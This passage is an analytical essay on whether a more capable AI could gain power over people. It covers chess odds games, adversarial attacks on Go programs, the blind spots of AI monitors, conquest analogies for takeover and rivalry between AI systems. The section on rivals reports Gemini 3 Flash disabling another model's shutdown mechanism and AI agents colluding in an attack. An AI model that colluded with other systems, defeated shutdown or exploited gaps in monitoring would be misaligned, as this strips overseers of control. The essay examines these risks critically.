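Even with a larger advantage, people have to play carefully to win. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that when people started with an extra rook against Leela, nobody won a game in which their accuracy score was below 97 per cent. Some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent, because Leela kept the position complicated until they made a mistake.

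These matches show that resources can make up for a lack of skill, but that the amount needed can rise quickly as the stronger side learns to play at a disadvantage. They also suggest that people would do better in a conflict that gave them time to think. People would start with much more than an extra rook, since they own the computers, power stations and armies. But a chess player can see every piece and knows that the game has begun, whereas people might not notice an AI system's first moves.

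### Weaknesses in strong Go programs

A weaker player can also win by finding something the stronger one does badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and his colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, the strongest open-source program for Go, a game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. The attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

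Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo: training it on positions from earlier attacks, alternating for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, and replacing the type of neural network it uses. Each defence could stop or nearly stop the original attack, but newly trained attackers still won many games.

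| Defending program | Positions it examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| No special defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on earlier attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separate new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, separate new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

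The defences made attacks harder, especially when the defender had more time to search. But most successful attacks used some version of the same ring, which beginners can easily learn to avoid. So a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit.

The attackers had an important advantage because they could practise as often as they liked against an unchanging copy of KataGo. Developers can do the same with an AI system before they release it, but people could not expect that opportunity with a system that was already acting against them and learning from its mistakes. The evidence is also worrying because people plan to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and a monitor could have blind spots like KataGo's.

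A weaker side can sometimes gain by giving up some of its choices. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that a driver who visibly can't swerve will beat a more intelligent opponent who doesn't want to crash. Similarly, people might build a data centre that cuts its own power after a security breach, so a machine would gain nothing by persuading or threatening the operators. This works only if the machine knows about the cut-off and can't disable it.

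### Conquerors who were not more intelligent

In a 2020 essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described three historical examples that point the other way, in which a small force beat a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean with at most a few thousand men.

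Kokotajlo argues that these men had better technology and more strategic cunning than their opponents, but not by a huge margin. They controlled a tiny fraction of the world's resources and knew little about the places they invaded. He concludes that an AI system with a moderate advantage might also be able to take over a large part of the world.

One objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that smallpox greatly helped the conquerors in the Americas, but Albuquerque's case is important because he had no such help. A stronger objection is that the conquerors relied on local allies. Tens of thousands of Cortés's soldiers came from peoples who already hated the Aztecs, and Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war. An AI system would similarly need people to work for it until it had enough robots, though it might be able to pay or deceive them. Kokotajlo also chose successful expeditions. In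 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them survived.

The essay shows that an attacker can conquer divided opponents with far less than humans' advantage over gorillas, so the weaknesses of the ape analogy are less reassuring than they first appear. The essay can't show how often such conquests succeed, and its point doesn't depend on the Spanish having been more intelligent than the Aztecs.

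### Whether thinking is enough

Russell answers Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but Kelly (2017) makes further arguments in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He points out that squirrels can remember where they hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He thinks minds, like machines, face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything won't do any one thing as well as a specialist. No single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, and he expects the same of thinking.

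The trade-off is probably real, but a machine would only need to be good at whatever brings power, such as hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design, and it could use specialised programs for some of these. Since Kelly wrote, language models have also advanced to the point where a single neural network can write code, prove theorems and hold conversations, so the trade-off seems smaller than he expected.

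Kelly's better argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can discover how cells age just by thinking about it. Researchers have to run experiments, and living cells take days or years to produce results. Even physicists a thousand times more intelligent would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

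This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would have astonishing new technology within days. It applies less to software, where a machine can run many experiments in seconds, or to plans that need only existing technology. A machine could also run many slow experiments at once. Kelly accepts that AI will greatly speed up discovery, so his argument is more about how fast a machine could gain power than about how much it could eventually have.

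### Motives, makers and rivals

Like LeCun, the psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligence produces a wish to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that humans have both traits because they evolved through competition, and that no law requires intelligent agents to become ruthless conquerors. This is a fair criticism of anyone who imagines a machine with a tyrant's personality, but it leaves open whether greater intelligence would give a machine more power over people. It also doesn't answer the argument about subgoals, which doesn't depend on a machine wishing to dominate.

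Unlike the apes, people are building their possible successors, which is a large advantage but doesn't guarantee control. In 1935, Australian officials released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads had little effect on the beetles and spread across much of the country, where they still poison native animals. Developers understand AI systems better than those officials understood toads, and can correct the systems' faults between versions. They would lose this advantage if a system could hide its faults or resist correction.

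Rival AI systems might also restrain one another. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, so that trials end much as they do now. She also points out that corporations pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual, but people have mostly kept them under control. She acknowledges the reply that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. A corporation staffed by copies of one AI system would lack this safeguard.

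Rivalry between AI systems protects people only if some of the systems care about people. Competition between logging companies didn't save the gorillas' forests. The systems also have to remain rivals, and some evidence already suggests they might not. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism to protect that model, and OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. Using systems from different companies, with different training, would make such cooperation less likely but would not rule it out.

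### Arguing by analogy

Matthew Barnett thinks people should mostly stop using analogies as arguments about AI risk. He accepts that analogies can help explain an idea, but thinks writers often choose ones that support what they already believe. Ajeya Cotra once compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could maul you as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He notes that people worried about AI readily criticize comparisons to a toaster or Google Maps, and wants them to be equally strict with their own. A rigorous argument would consider all the relevant cases, including those that point the other way.

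Barnett also described the future he expects, in which AI systems are "born directly into our society" and people shape them to fill human roles. One reader replied that this was an analogy too, because it made AI systems sound like children, and that hidden comparisons are harder to criticise than open ones. Barnett answered that he had clearly labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument.

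Other readers defended analogies more generally. One thought it made no sense to ask whether AI is more like aliens or domestic animals without saying which feature was in question. Physicists compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody objects that the two differ in other ways. Another reader suggested that an analogy should start an investigation, because two things that are alike in one way may be alike in others, and someone then has to check.

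Barnett's criticism applies to anyone who treats the fate of gorillas as a forecast, because we can't infer from one case how often more intelligent agents take control from less intelligent ones. The comparison still supports the more modest claim that a species can lose control of its future to another that bears it no ill will.
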